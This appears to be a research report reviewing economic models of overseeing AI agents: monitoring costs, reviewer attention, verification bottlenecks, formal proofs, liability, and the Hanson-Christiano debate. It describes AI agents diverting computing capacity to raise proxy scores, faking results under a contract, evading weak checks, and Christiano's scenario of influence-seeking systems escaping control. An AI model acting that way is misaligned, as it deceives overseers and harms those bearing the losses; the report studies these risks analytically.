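If G(n) = n², these give n = 1/√(r·c·σ²) and b = v/2. With r·c·σ² = 0.01, the principal runs ten agents. If the variance of the error quadruples, the principal runs five and pays each the same bonus. Ray proves that the bonus stays constant only when G is a constant times a power of n. Otherwise the bonus may fall, but by less than it would if the team size were fixed.

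A supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent, can spend effort m on monitoring, at a cost of k per unit, and this divides the variance by m. The principal can't see m either, so it ties the supervisor's pay to the same measure of output. The supervisor also dislikes variable pay and therefore monitors in order to steady its own income. With G(n) = n², the best team size becomes

n = (v/(4·c·σ·√(r·k)))²

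The table shows an example made for this report, with v = 8 and c, r and σ all equal to 1. The bonus is 4 in every row.

| Who monitors | Unit cost k | Best n | m | Spending on monitoring | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | – | 1 | – | – | 16 |
| Supervisor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Supervisor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Supervisor | 1/4 | 16 | 256 | 64 | 128 |

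When the unit cost of monitoring falls from 1 to 1/4, the team quadruples and so does spending on monitoring. The basic model leaves out this scale effect because it fixes the loss at stake. The supervisor in this example is worth hiring only if it lets the principal more than double the team.

If the measurement noise σ doubles, the principal cuts the team to a quarter of its size, and the supervisor does a quarter as much monitoring. Ray also finds that a supervisor is most useful at intermediate levels of noise, because an automatic system is good enough when noise is low and a supervisor costs too much when it is high. That result assumes a fixed team size. If the principal also chooses the team size n, and G is a power of n, Ray's formulas imply that lower noise always strengthens the case for a supervisor, because the team grows until measurement is a problem again.

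Better supervisors and better agents are complements in this model. Profit in the example is proportional to 1/(c³·k), where c is the agents' cost of effort and k is the cost of supervision. Halving k doubles profit, which is a larger gain when c is already low. Because "better" agents here are those with a low cost of effort, the result has little bearing on alignment.

Ray gives numerical simulations but no experiments, and assumes that the agents are identical and respond to pay. The limit on team size depends on two further assumptions. The first is that agents dislike variable pay, to a degree measured by r. If r were zero, the best team would be infinitely large. Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike variable pay because a bad result could exhaust its computing budget, and also interprets r as a preference for safety. The second interpretation is unconvincing, since r describes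 the agents' attitude to pay and not the principal's fear of an accident. The other assumption is that measurement error grows faster than the team. If separate logs kept each agent's errors independent, the error variance would grow only in proportion to the number of agents. Under automatic monitoring, each additional agent would then raise profit, though by less than the one before.

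## Models in which human checkers are scarce or slacken

In Ray's model, the principal can always hire a supervisor, who monitors as much as the pay makes worthwhile. People who check AI agents may also be less attentive to an agent that is usually right, and too few of them may have the experience to judge its work.

### Who decides, and who bothers to learn

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who gives authority over a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants. The person can learn how good the options are, but learning takes effort, which is wasted if the AI decides.

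A simplified version, worked out for this report, runs in three steps:

1. The principal chooses how reliable the AI is and who has authority.
2. The person chooses how much effort to put into learning.
3. Whoever has authority decides, if they have found a good option. If not, the other one may decide.

Suppose the AI finds a good option with probability p, and that option is worth 100 to the principal and 4 to the person. The person finds one with probability e, at a personal cost of 5e², and that option is worth 80 to the principal and 8 to the person. If neither finds anything, nobody gains.

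The principal can't order the person to make an effort, so the incentive constraint is that e must be what the person would choose. If the AI has authority, the person's effort makes a difference only when the AI finds nothing, and the person chooses e = 0.8(1 − p). If the person has authority, effort always makes a difference, but the person loses less by failing because the AI may step in, and the person chooses e = 0.8 − 0.4p.

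| AI's reliability, p | Effort if the person has authority | Principal's payoff | Effort if the AI has authority | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64.0 | 0.80 | 64.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 63.2 | 0.64 | 61.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 68.0 | 0.40 | 66.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 80.0 | 0.16 | 82.6 |

The principal should leave authority with the person until p reaches two thirds, even though the AI's choices are worth more. If effort stayed at 0.6 no matter who had authority, giving it to the AI at p = 0.5 would be worth 74 instead of 66, so the principal would do it.

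Improving reliability also adds less value when the person's effort falls in response. With the person in charge, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 4 if effort didn't change, but it adds only 3.2 because effort falls, so a principal who paid 3.5 for the improvement would lose money. An AI with p = 0.2 leaves the principal worse off than having no AI, even if it's free.

A biased AI can help the principal by making the person work harder. Suppose the principal replaces the AI at p = 0.5 with one whose choices are worth 90 to the principal and nothing to the person. The person raises their effort from 0.6 to 0.8 to avoid leaving the decision to the AI, and the principal's payoff rises from 68 to 73. The person's payoff after the cost of effort falls from 3.8 to 3.2, so they might ask for higher pay.

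In Athey and colleagues' model, a principal who wants the person to make an effort is more likely to leave authority with that person, invests less in the AI's reliability, and may adopt a biased AI.

### Better agents and lazier reviewers

The same logic applies to a person who reviews an agent's finished work. Suppose a reviewer earns a reward for each error found, and the effort of reviewing a job rises with the square of the chance of catching an error in it. The share of errors the reviewer catches is then proportional to how common errors are. The table assumes 1,000 jobs and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors when one job in ten has one.

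| Jobs with an error | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 8% | 9.2 |

Alignment investment that halves the agent's errors raises the number that get past the reviewer by 50%. That number returns to 20 only when the agent makes a quarter as many errors as it did originally. In the basic model, the principal also monitored a better agent less, but only where the savings exceeded the added loss. Here the reviewer checks less even though the principal bears the resulting loss. The returns to alignment investment are negative at first and positive later, so a firm that judged a training programme by its first improvement might wrongly abandon it.

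The principal has better ways to keep a reviewer attentive than buying a worse agent. It could double the reward per error when errors become half as common. The reviewer would again catch 80 per cent, only 10 errors would get through, and the total rewards would stay the same. The principal could also plant known errors among the real jobs, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Planted errors keep the reviewer looking without causing any loss, provided the reviewer can't tell them from real ones. Both remedies get harder to use as the agent improves. If real errors fall from one in ten to one in 10,000, the reward per error has to be a thousand times larger, and a reviewer might be tempted to invent errors.

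### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, focuses more on the shortage of human checkers than on lapses in their attention. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience.

The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. With some letters changed to avoid clashes, the two costs for task i are:

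- automating: i/K, where K is computing power
- verifying: w·t(i)/S, where w is the wage, t(i) is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the checkers' stock of experience

Checking work is more of a burden when the outcome takes longer to appear, even if the checker spends only an hour on the case, because whoever approved the work remains answerable for it until the outcome is known. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. Experience reduces the burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

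A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the task if that costs less than a budget, B. Let F be the share of all tasks that pass the first test and V the share that pass the second. Then:

- the *measurability gap* is Δ = F − V
- the *verifiable share*, s, is the share of tasks that pass both tests

F equals wK until it reaches 1, so enough computing power makes every task worth automating. V doesn't depend on K and rises only with more experience, bigger budgets, lower wages or faster feedback. Once agents can do everything, s equals V and the gap is 1 − V.

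Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many tasks they can't afford to verify, partly because others would bear some of the loss. The gap, Δ, roughly measures how many. Suppose half of all tasks are worth automating, half are affordable to verify, and the two properties are unrelated. Then Δ is zero, even though firms can't afford to verify half of the tasks they automate. Catalini and colleagues concede that the danger comes from F − s, which is 0.25 in this example, but they use Δ in their equation for alignment.

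### Alignment as a stock that decays

Most models in the preceding sections treat alignment as something the principal buys once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats it as a stock, τ, between 0 and 1, that needs upkeep like a road. If h is the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying agents, and η is how sensitive alignment is to the gap, then for a positive gap

dτ/dt = h(1 − τ) − ηΔτ

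The first term is maintenance, which achieves less as alignment approaches 1. The second is drift. If h and Δ stay constant, alignment settles at

τ* = h/(h + ηΔ)

Without any oversight, it decays at the rate ηΔ.

Plotting τ* against the gap for a given h gives the *alignment maintenance frontier*. Alignment improves when it is below this curve and declines when it is above. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, spending a tenth of human time on oversight sustains an alignment of 0.2, and spending half sustains about 0.56. Holding alignment at 0.9 requires h = 9ηΔ, which is impossible when ηΔ is above 1/9 because h can't exceed 1.

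The loss in this model is proportional to (1 − τ)(1 − s), the misaligned part of the work times the unverified part. When agents can do every task and η is 1, raising oversight time h from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts this product from 0.32 to 0.18 if the gap is 0.4, but only from 0.13 to 0.06 if the gap is 0.2. Oversight time and wider verifiability are therefore substitutes, since extra oversight reduces the loss by less when more of the work is verifiable. The model can't be used to test whether monitoring and alignment investment are also substitutes, because h combines the two.

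The assumption that alignment decays needs more support. A finished model doesn't change on its own. Catalini and colleagues say that uncorrected agents pursue whatever is measured, and that agents trained on other agents' output accumulate errors. Both effects would require further training or new kinds of task. A developer that releases a new model every few months may well have to keep working to hold alignment steady, but a firm that runs one fixed model on the same invoices every week has much less reason to expect drift. The paper doesn't estimate η for either case.

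### Fewer juniors, fewer experts

Checkers get their experience by doing the work. In the simplest version of the model, experience changes at the rate

dS/dt = j + p − dS

where j is time spent on routine work, p is time spent on deliberate practice such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date. It settles at (j + p)/d. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, the stock of experience eventually halves and verifying any task costs twice as much. Firms can then afford to check only work whose results show up in half the time. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*.

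The loss would come slowly. If a tenth of experience fades each year, half of the decline happens in about seven years. A law firm that stopped hiring trainees could rely on its existing partners for a long time before noticing that nobody was ready to replace them.

As evidence, the paper cites work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on falling demand for entry-level staff in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites an experiment by Ju and Aral in which people paired with an AI sent 18 per cent fewer social messages than people paired with each other, which may mean that juniors learn less from colleagues. These findings are relevant to whether juniors get less practice, but they don't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

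Experts may also train their own replacements, because each correction they make can become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, and treat it only as a way of making automation cheaper. But a record of what experts rejected, and why, could presumably be used to train both checkers and agents.

Their main remedy is more practice, with AI supplying realistic simulations. They note that agents can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly, so simulations can bring people up to the frontier of what is known but not past it.

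The conclusion that verification becomes more expensive when there are fewer experts depends on how wages change with experience. In an extension, the paper lets wages rise faster than experience, so more experienced checkers cost more per task even though they work faster. If the same formula applied to the economy's total stock of experience, losing experts would make verification cheaper, which is the opposite of the junior-loop result. The paper uses the same letter for an individual's experience and the economy's stock of it, and doesn't reconcile the two cases.

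### AI checkers that share the agent's blind spots

The paper also allows for AI checkers. If firms can use them, the cost of verification is the lower of w·t(i)/S and ξ/K, where ξ is the amount of computing a check takes. Verification then gets cheaper as computing power grows, just as automation does.

Catalini and colleagues consider this saving an illusion. A checker built and trained in the same way as the agent will tend to make the same mistakes, so it is likely to accept the agent's plausible errors. They represent this by multiplying η by κ, a penalty for correlated errors that they assume is much larger than 1.

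Whether AI checks make drift worse depends on κ and on how much the checks actually narrow the gap. If they narrow it from 0.4 to 0.04, drift gets worse only if κ is above 10. If they only appear to narrow it and firms miss as many problems as before, drift gets worse whenever κ is above 1. The paper measures neither κ nor the actual change in the gap.

Shared blind spots make a second check less useful, as with five copies of one monitoring model, but a check that catches something still helps if nobody else relaxes. However, people do relax. Suppose the principal puts an AI checker in front of the reviewer who lets 20 of 100 errors through, and the checker catches 40 errors but shares the agent's blind spots on the other 60. The reviewer now meets an error in only 6 per cent of jobs and catches 48 per cent of those errors, so about 31 get through instead of 20. The AI checker would have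 to catch 75 errors to leave the principal no worse off than without it. This example combines the two models, and is a better argument against careless use of AI checkers than a large κ that nobody has measured.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The kernel of a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean is a checker that doesn't share the agent's blind spots, because it is a small conventional program and not a language model. In a *machine-checked proof*, someone states a property in a formal language, and the kernel confirms that every step of the proof follows by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how clever or devious they were.

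Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). A person reading a line a second without a break would need more than five years to get through them, but nobody has to read them because Rocq's kernel checked them.

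According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 points where existing tests feed data into the libraries, and show that the program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes. They apply to a model of a single-threaded system and don't rule out other kinds of bug.

In a similar case from mathematics, Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the theorem rather than an easier one.

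*Some Simple Economics of AGI* covers such cases. It lists mathematical proofs among the domains of "easy verification", where checking an answer is much easier than understanding it. It also reclassifies any check that a machine can perform, such as a software test, as ordinary execution, so only the remaining checks count as verification by people. This makes the claim that human time limits verification true largely by definition. The open question is how fast the set of checks that still need people shrinks.

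### Who checks the specification?

A kernel checks that a program has the stated property, but not whether that property is what the principal wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another team's method for producing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 1.9 per cent came with a proof tied to a separately written specification, and 94.7 per cent came with no formal claim about their result.

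Those figures reflect the method more than the model, since the method's prompts didn't ask for such claims. A second test is more informative. Vempaty and colleagues built their own system, which ships only programs whose proofs refer to a specification, and 11 to 15 per cent of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

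Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models of the code. They work for a verification firm, which has an interest in that work being difficult, but their examples are good. In one, Claude was asked to model the coordination protocol in a real database and returned a model close to the one in the protocol's original paper. The model passed every formal check but had little to do with the database's code. They also cite a study in which AI-written specifications left out assumptions or accepted wrong outputs. AI judges missed a quarter of those faults, so they are useful but much less reliable than a proof-checking kernel.

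People therefore still have to read specifications, but not for every piece of work. If an expert needs 40 hours to get a specification right and half an hour to review one output by hand, the specification starts to save time after 80 outputs, as long as machine checking takes almost none. Claude's library proofs also saved specification work, because they took their properties from existing tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* goes further and describes a tool that takes any program in one proof language and generates the theorem that a correct translation into another must satisfy. People design the generator once, and it then covers every translation. This works because the original program already defines what the translation should do, whereas a firm that asks an agent for a marketing plan has no original to check it against.

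AI may also get better at writing specifications. In an evaluation of Claude Code summarised by ScienceToStartup, its specifications were arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of problems, though they passed a stricter automatic comparison with the correct answer for 81.3 per cent.

Human checking seems to be the constraint in some security work. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that finding flaws is now easy to do in parallel, and that the slow part is verifying and ranking them and writing fixes. In an update on Project Glasswing, a security project, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of these (28 per cent) and found about nine in ten to be real. A backlog in one project doesn't prove a lasting limit,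 but it is consistent with a widening gap between how fast models find flaws and how fast people can check them.

The model can accommodate both findings if computing power makes checking almost free for some share of tasks, f, and leaves the rest to people. Once agents can do everything, the gap is (1 − f)(1 − V), where V is now the share of the remaining tasks that people can afford to verify. With V = 0.5, raising f from zero to 0.3 narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.35. If h is 0.1 and η is 1, alignment then settles at 0.22 instead of 0.17, so machine-checked proofs make only a modest difference when f is 0.3. Raising alignment to 0.5 with the same amount of human time would require an f of 0.8, and most of those tasks would have to come from outside software and mathematics.

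## When one party pays and another bears the loss

Most of the models so far have one principal who pays for monitoring and alignment and bears the whole residual loss. In practice a developer usually aligns the agent, a user monitors it, and some of the harm falls on people who did neither.

Suppose a firm pays for all of its monitoring but bears only a share s of the loss. A calculation made for this report takes two lines. The firm minimises c_m·m + s·L(m), so it stops when

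s·(−L′(m)) = c_m, or −L′(m) = c_m/s

If the firm bears a quarter of the loss (s = 1/4), it stops adding monitoring when the last dollar it spends prevents four dollars of loss, although society would gain from continuing until the last dollar prevents only one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches the same conclusion about firms that deploy AI agents.

In the first worked case of the basic model, with both unit costs at 1, a firm that bears an eighth of the loss buys 4 units each of monitoring and alignment instead of 9. Its own costs come to 13, but the total cost to everyone rises from 28 to 48, as it did for the principal who underestimated the loss eightfold. Better information would correct that principal's mistake, but it wouldn't change the firm's choice, because others bear the rest of the loss.

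This result holds for any loss function, not only one with diminishing returns. Let C be the firm's total spending and L the resulting loss, and let C* and L* be the values that minimise the sum of spending and loss. The firm minimises C + sL, so C + sL ≤ C* + sL*. Since C* and L* minimise the full sum, C* + L* ≤ C + L. Adding the two inequalities gives L ≥ L*, and the first then gives C ≤ C*. The firm therefore never spends more in total than is best for everyone.

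The shape does determine the size of the shortfall. In the earlier example where checking works only if the agent keeps honest records, with H = 1000 and c = 900, a firm buys as much of both investments as it can if it bears 91 per cent of the loss, but buys neither if it bears 89 per cent.

### A developer who aligns and a user who pays

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) studies a user who pays a developer to build a system that meets ethical standards. The developer chooses high or low alignment. High alignment costs the developer more and raises the user's expected benefit, but doesn't guarantee a good result. The user always sees the benefit, π, but may not see how much work the developer put into alignment.

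Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is worth 100 to the user if it behaves well and nothing otherwise. High alignment costs the developer 15 and works 90 per cent of the time, while low alignment costs 5 and works 60 per cent of the time. The average surplus is 75 with high alignment and 55 with low.

If the user can see the alignment level, a contract can specify high alignment for a flat payment of 15. Yoo and Giannetti show that a flat payment is the only optimal contract when the developer dislikes risk and the user doesn't mind it.

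If the user can't see it, the developer would take the 15, choose low alignment and keep 10. Yoo and Giannetti's solution is to pay the developer

w(π) = π − α

so that the developer receives the whole benefit and pays the user a fixed sum, α. In the example, α is 75. High alignment then earns the developer 90 − 15 − 75 = 0 on average, while low alignment earns 60 − 5 − 75 = −20. The developer chooses high alignment, and the user gets 75, as if nothing were hidden. This is the old remedy of selling the agent the firm, and it works because the developer now bears the whole loss.

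It also exposes the developer to a lot of risk. Nine times in ten the developer gains 10, and one time in ten it loses 90. Yoo and Giannetti therefore prove the result only for a risk-neutral developer. They acknowledge that hidden alignment otherwise reduces welfare, but don't work out the best contract for that case. The developer must also be able to pay. If a failure could cost more than the developer owns, some of the loss stays with the user under any contract.

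Yoo and Giannetti conclude that developers and users should share responsibility. They say users who want stricter alignment must pay for it, and should also follow the design specifications, monitor the system and correct unethical results. The claim about payment follows from the model, but the one about monitoring doesn't, because monitoring isn't one of the user's choices in the model. The contract would even discourage monitoring, since the user gets 75 whether or not the system works.

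Suppose the user could spend 4 on monitoring that raises the chance of success by 7 percentage points at either level of alignment. Monitoring would be worth 7, but the user would not buy it under this contract. A better contract makes the developer bear 40 per cent of the cost of failure and the user 60 per cent. High alignment then saves the developer 30 × 0.4 = 12 and costs an extra 10, while monitoring saves the user 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and costs 4, so both invest.

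Such a split works here because each party has only two options. If both investments vary smoothly, each party invests the right amount only when it bears the whole loss, so no split can make both do so. A regulator could solve this by fining each party the full loss.

### A loss that falls on everyone

A developer and a user can sign a contract with each other, but not with everyone a failure might harm. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies such a loss in a model of a whole economy.

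Each of many identical firms owns computing capacity K and hands it to an AI agent. The agent diverts an amount x to an unauthorised task that raises its proxy score, and uses the rest productively. The firm then hires workers to go with the useful capacity. Finally, a common loss may destroy part of everyone's income. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't dictate how it uses the capacity. With some letters changed, the agent maximises

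R·profit(K − x) + ψ·log(1 + x/x₀)

where R is the share of income that firms expect to keep after allowing for the common loss, ψ is the agent's weight on its proxy score, and x₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. An agent that diverts anything does so until

R × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ/(x₀ + x)

Prices and wages restrain diversion by changing the left side of this condition. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful capacity and want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful capacity then earns more, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

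With the production function from Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity cuts output and wages by 13 per cent and raises the profit from one more unit of that capacity by 74 per cent. A calculation made for this report shows that this profit would rise by 59 per cent even if wages stayed the same, so most of the increase comes from the scarcity of useful capacity rather than from lower wages. Neither scarcity nor lower wages would restrain an agent that cared only about its proxy score.

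The common loss weakens this discipline. Its probability is 1 − exp(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how sensitive the probability is to X. The loss reduces profits but not the agent's proxy score. For example, a coding agent still gets credit for passing a test even if its firm later loses income. More diversion therefore lowers R and makes useful work less attractive relative to the proxy. This effect would disappear if the loss reduced profits and proxy scores in the same proportion.

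How much agents divert can then depend on how much diversion they expect. In an example where the common loss destroys 99 per cent of income, agents with the same aims divert either about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable if agents revise their expectations in the way Pinter describes. The chance of a common loss is about 14 per cent with low diversion and 99 per cent with high diversion, so agents have more reason to pursue profits when they expect low diversion.

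This makes the returns to alignment investment uneven. In the example, diversion is always high if ψ is above about 0.027 and zero if ψ is below about 0.017. Between those values, high and low diversion are both possible. Developers could cut ψ by more than a third and still leave the economy with high diversion, while a slightly larger cut would rule it out.

### Do owners verify too little?

Owners in Pinter's model can also pay for verification, which lowers ψ. The two-line calculation suggests they will buy too little, because each owner ignores its own agent's effect on the common risk.

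Pinter finds an effect in the opposite direction. Each owner takes wages as given when deciding how much to verify. If all owners verify more, useful production expands, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so agents return less capacity to it than each owner expected. Without a common loss, owners verify too much, and a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off. If there is a common loss, verification also reduces the risk of it, so owners may verify too much or too little.

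In the paper's numerical example, Pinter's formulas put the benefit of lower risk at about four times the cost of the wage effect, so the owners verify too little. If the risk were about a quarter as sensitive to diversion, the two effects would roughly cancel. The claim that firms underspend on monitoring is therefore less secure for a whole economy than for a single firm with fixed prices.

Pinter has a firmer result about moving money from capacity to verification. Suppose all owners start from the amounts they would choose for themselves, then cut capacity slightly and spend the savings on verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful work initially stays the same and diversion falls by the full amount of the cut. The common risk then falls, which encourages agents to do more useful work. In the numerical example, raising verification from 0.81 to 0.82 costs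 as much as about 0.005 units of capacity, out of 1.2. The result holds for small changes, provided the feedback from risk to diversion isn't too strong.

### Numbers from AI models

To get a sense of magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models (recent versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok) for plausible inputs, three times each. Each model considered an imaginary economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. Pinter asked how strongly the agents would value their proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

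With the central answers, the economic model has a single equilibrium in each of the twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These figures imply an expected common loss of between 0.01 and 0.24 per cent of income. In every case, diversion itself reduces output by more than the expected common loss, with reductions of up to 0.7 per cent. If the answers were right, most of the expected cost of misalignment would come from lost production rather than common disasters.

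There is little reason to trust the answers that far. As Pinter acknowledges, low diversion is mostly an input, because most of the answers stated how much agents would divert without a common risk. The twelve answers are also far from independent. For diversion without a common risk, Claude's central answers were 1 to 2 per cent, GPT's about 2, Gemini's 4 to 6.5 and Grok's 5 to 6, so asking the same model again added little. The answers also differed on what counts as diversion, with some describing cheating on tests within a firm and others describing actions that affect shared systems. Pinter couldn't verify the exact model versions or settings.

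Two of the 36 scenarios that the AI models also supplied imply much higher chances of a common loss, at 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter also produced an economy with several equilibria by combining values from within the ranges in one response, although no AI model had proposed that combination. The exercise shows which assumptions would be needed for a low or high risk, but it doesn't measure the risk of any real system.

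### Liability, audits and capacity limits

Liability raises s directly. Darapaneni and colleagues draw on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which assigns liability to whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, each should bear some liability. They argue that current rules don't assign liability this way for AI agents, because a supervisor who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

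Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms bear the damage to their reputations, but the provider can charge higher fees for a safer model. Higher fines for accidents increase total investment in safety training but also reduce profits, which could slow adoption. The results are similar when the provider is also liable, presumably because the negotiated fee can be adjusted to offset the liability.

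The provider may still invest too little because it captures only part of what its training saves the firms. Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider that captures half of the gains might use only about a quarter of the training data that would maximise the industry's profit. This assumes that the provider charges a subscription fee, that the firms still do some safety training of their own, and that the parameter for how well the provider's data transfers to the firms' tasks is 0.5. The firms, by contrast, invest more than is best for the industry because each wants an advantage over its rivals. Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors but not catastrophic risks.

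Pinter doesn't analyse liability, which would be hard to apply to the common loss in that model because the loss depends on the total diversion of many small firms.

A required audit or safety standard works without anyone measuring the loss, but its effect depends on whom it covers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who makes a general AI system and a specialist who adapts it. The two parties agree how to share the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds to it. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of its own contribution. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, assumes that the two parties share the revenue equally.

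| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than no standard. The developer stops investing because the specialist will make the whole investment for a tiny profit rather than leave the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak standard for the specialist that makes the product less safe if the two share revenue. Standards for both can make the product safer and both parties richer, because each can rely on the other to invest.

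Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so a provider that cuts back on safety earns less from each firm.

In Tsoy's model, a mild audit of the provider can leave the final product no safer, because the firms reduce their own training to match. It can still save money, since the provider trains the AI once for all the firms. A strict audit makes the product safer but might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes regulators can enforce all these rules perfectly.

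A limit on capacity reduces what agents can divert. In the one-sector version of Pinter's model, owners install too much AI capacity, because each ignores how its own investment raises wages and the risk they all share. In one example they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best.

With two sectors, a limit on capacity can do harm. Suppose software agents divert a lot of capacity and agents that make consumer devices divert very little. More capacity for devices makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws some software capacity back into useful work. In Pinter's example, a small charge on capacity in the sector with high diversion makes people better off, while the same charge in the sector with low diversion makes them worse off. A charge on both sectors, set at a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity, produces a small gain, worth about 0.05 per cent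 of consumption.

Pinter warns that setting a different charge for each sector would require precise estimates. Moving money from capacity to verification depends less on such estimates because, under the conditions described above, it helps in any sector where agents divert capacity, even one with too little capacity.

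## Whether AI agents behave as the models assume

Most of the models above take their assumptions about the agent from economics. They assume that the agent weighs rewards against costs, chooses among actions the principal could list in advance, and works under an enforceable contract. Economists and AI safety researchers have argued since 2019 about whether theory based on these assumptions applies to very capable AI. Experiments have tested a few of the assumptions on language models.

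### The dispute over the agency literature

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, and these goals drift away from what people want. In his scenario, some systems also come to seek influence, and eventually people can't take back control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency problems.

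Hanson expects agency losses to grow roughly in line with activity. If AI agents produce twice as much, their principals lose about twice as much to agency failures and the agents earn about twice the rent, which still leaves the principals better off. A catastrophe would require losses to outgrow the benefits, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the literature. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, difficulty replacing agents, and coordination among them, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Models typically assume a perfectly rational agent and still predict modest rents and failures.

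Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. Hanson suspects that the child does better with cleverer ministers, and it is far from obvious that the child does worse. Anyone who thinks AI agents differ from ministers in this respect should therefore have to argue for it.

Carlier and Davidson replied in 2020, after consulting several contract theorists, that the literature is weak evidence either way. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also called the existing models brittle, because results can depend heavily on the exact assumptions and may not carry over to new situations. Most models assume that courts enforce the contract, but enforcement might fail if an AI agent became more powerful than the courts and the police.

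Carlier and Davidson's most important point is that nearly all agency models assume the principal can list every action open to the agent. Even a perfectly rational agent in such a model only picks the best action on the list, but a more capable agent may think of actions that aren't on it. They cite Stuart Russell's story of a machine that is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

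An example made for this report adds one unlisted action to the contract from the introduction, which paid a bonus of 3 for a result of 7. Under that contract, the agent worked hard and earned 0.5 after its costs, and the principal kept 3.5. Suppose the agent discovers that it can fake a 7 at a cost of 0.5 while producing nothing of value. Faking earns it 2.5, so it fakes every time, and the principal loses 3 on each job. The principal's best contract is now worse than no contract, even though the agent reasons no better than before.

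Carlier and Davidson doubted that such models would teach much, because the harm follows so directly from the action the modeller adds. Hanson replied in the comments that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He also argued that agents often surprise real principals, so economists would have had good reason to model surprise if ignoring it made agency models fail. Carlier and Davidson conceded that a sudden AI catastrophe would require surprise on an unusual scale, which counts against that scenario. But they thought a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would fairly naturally produce it.

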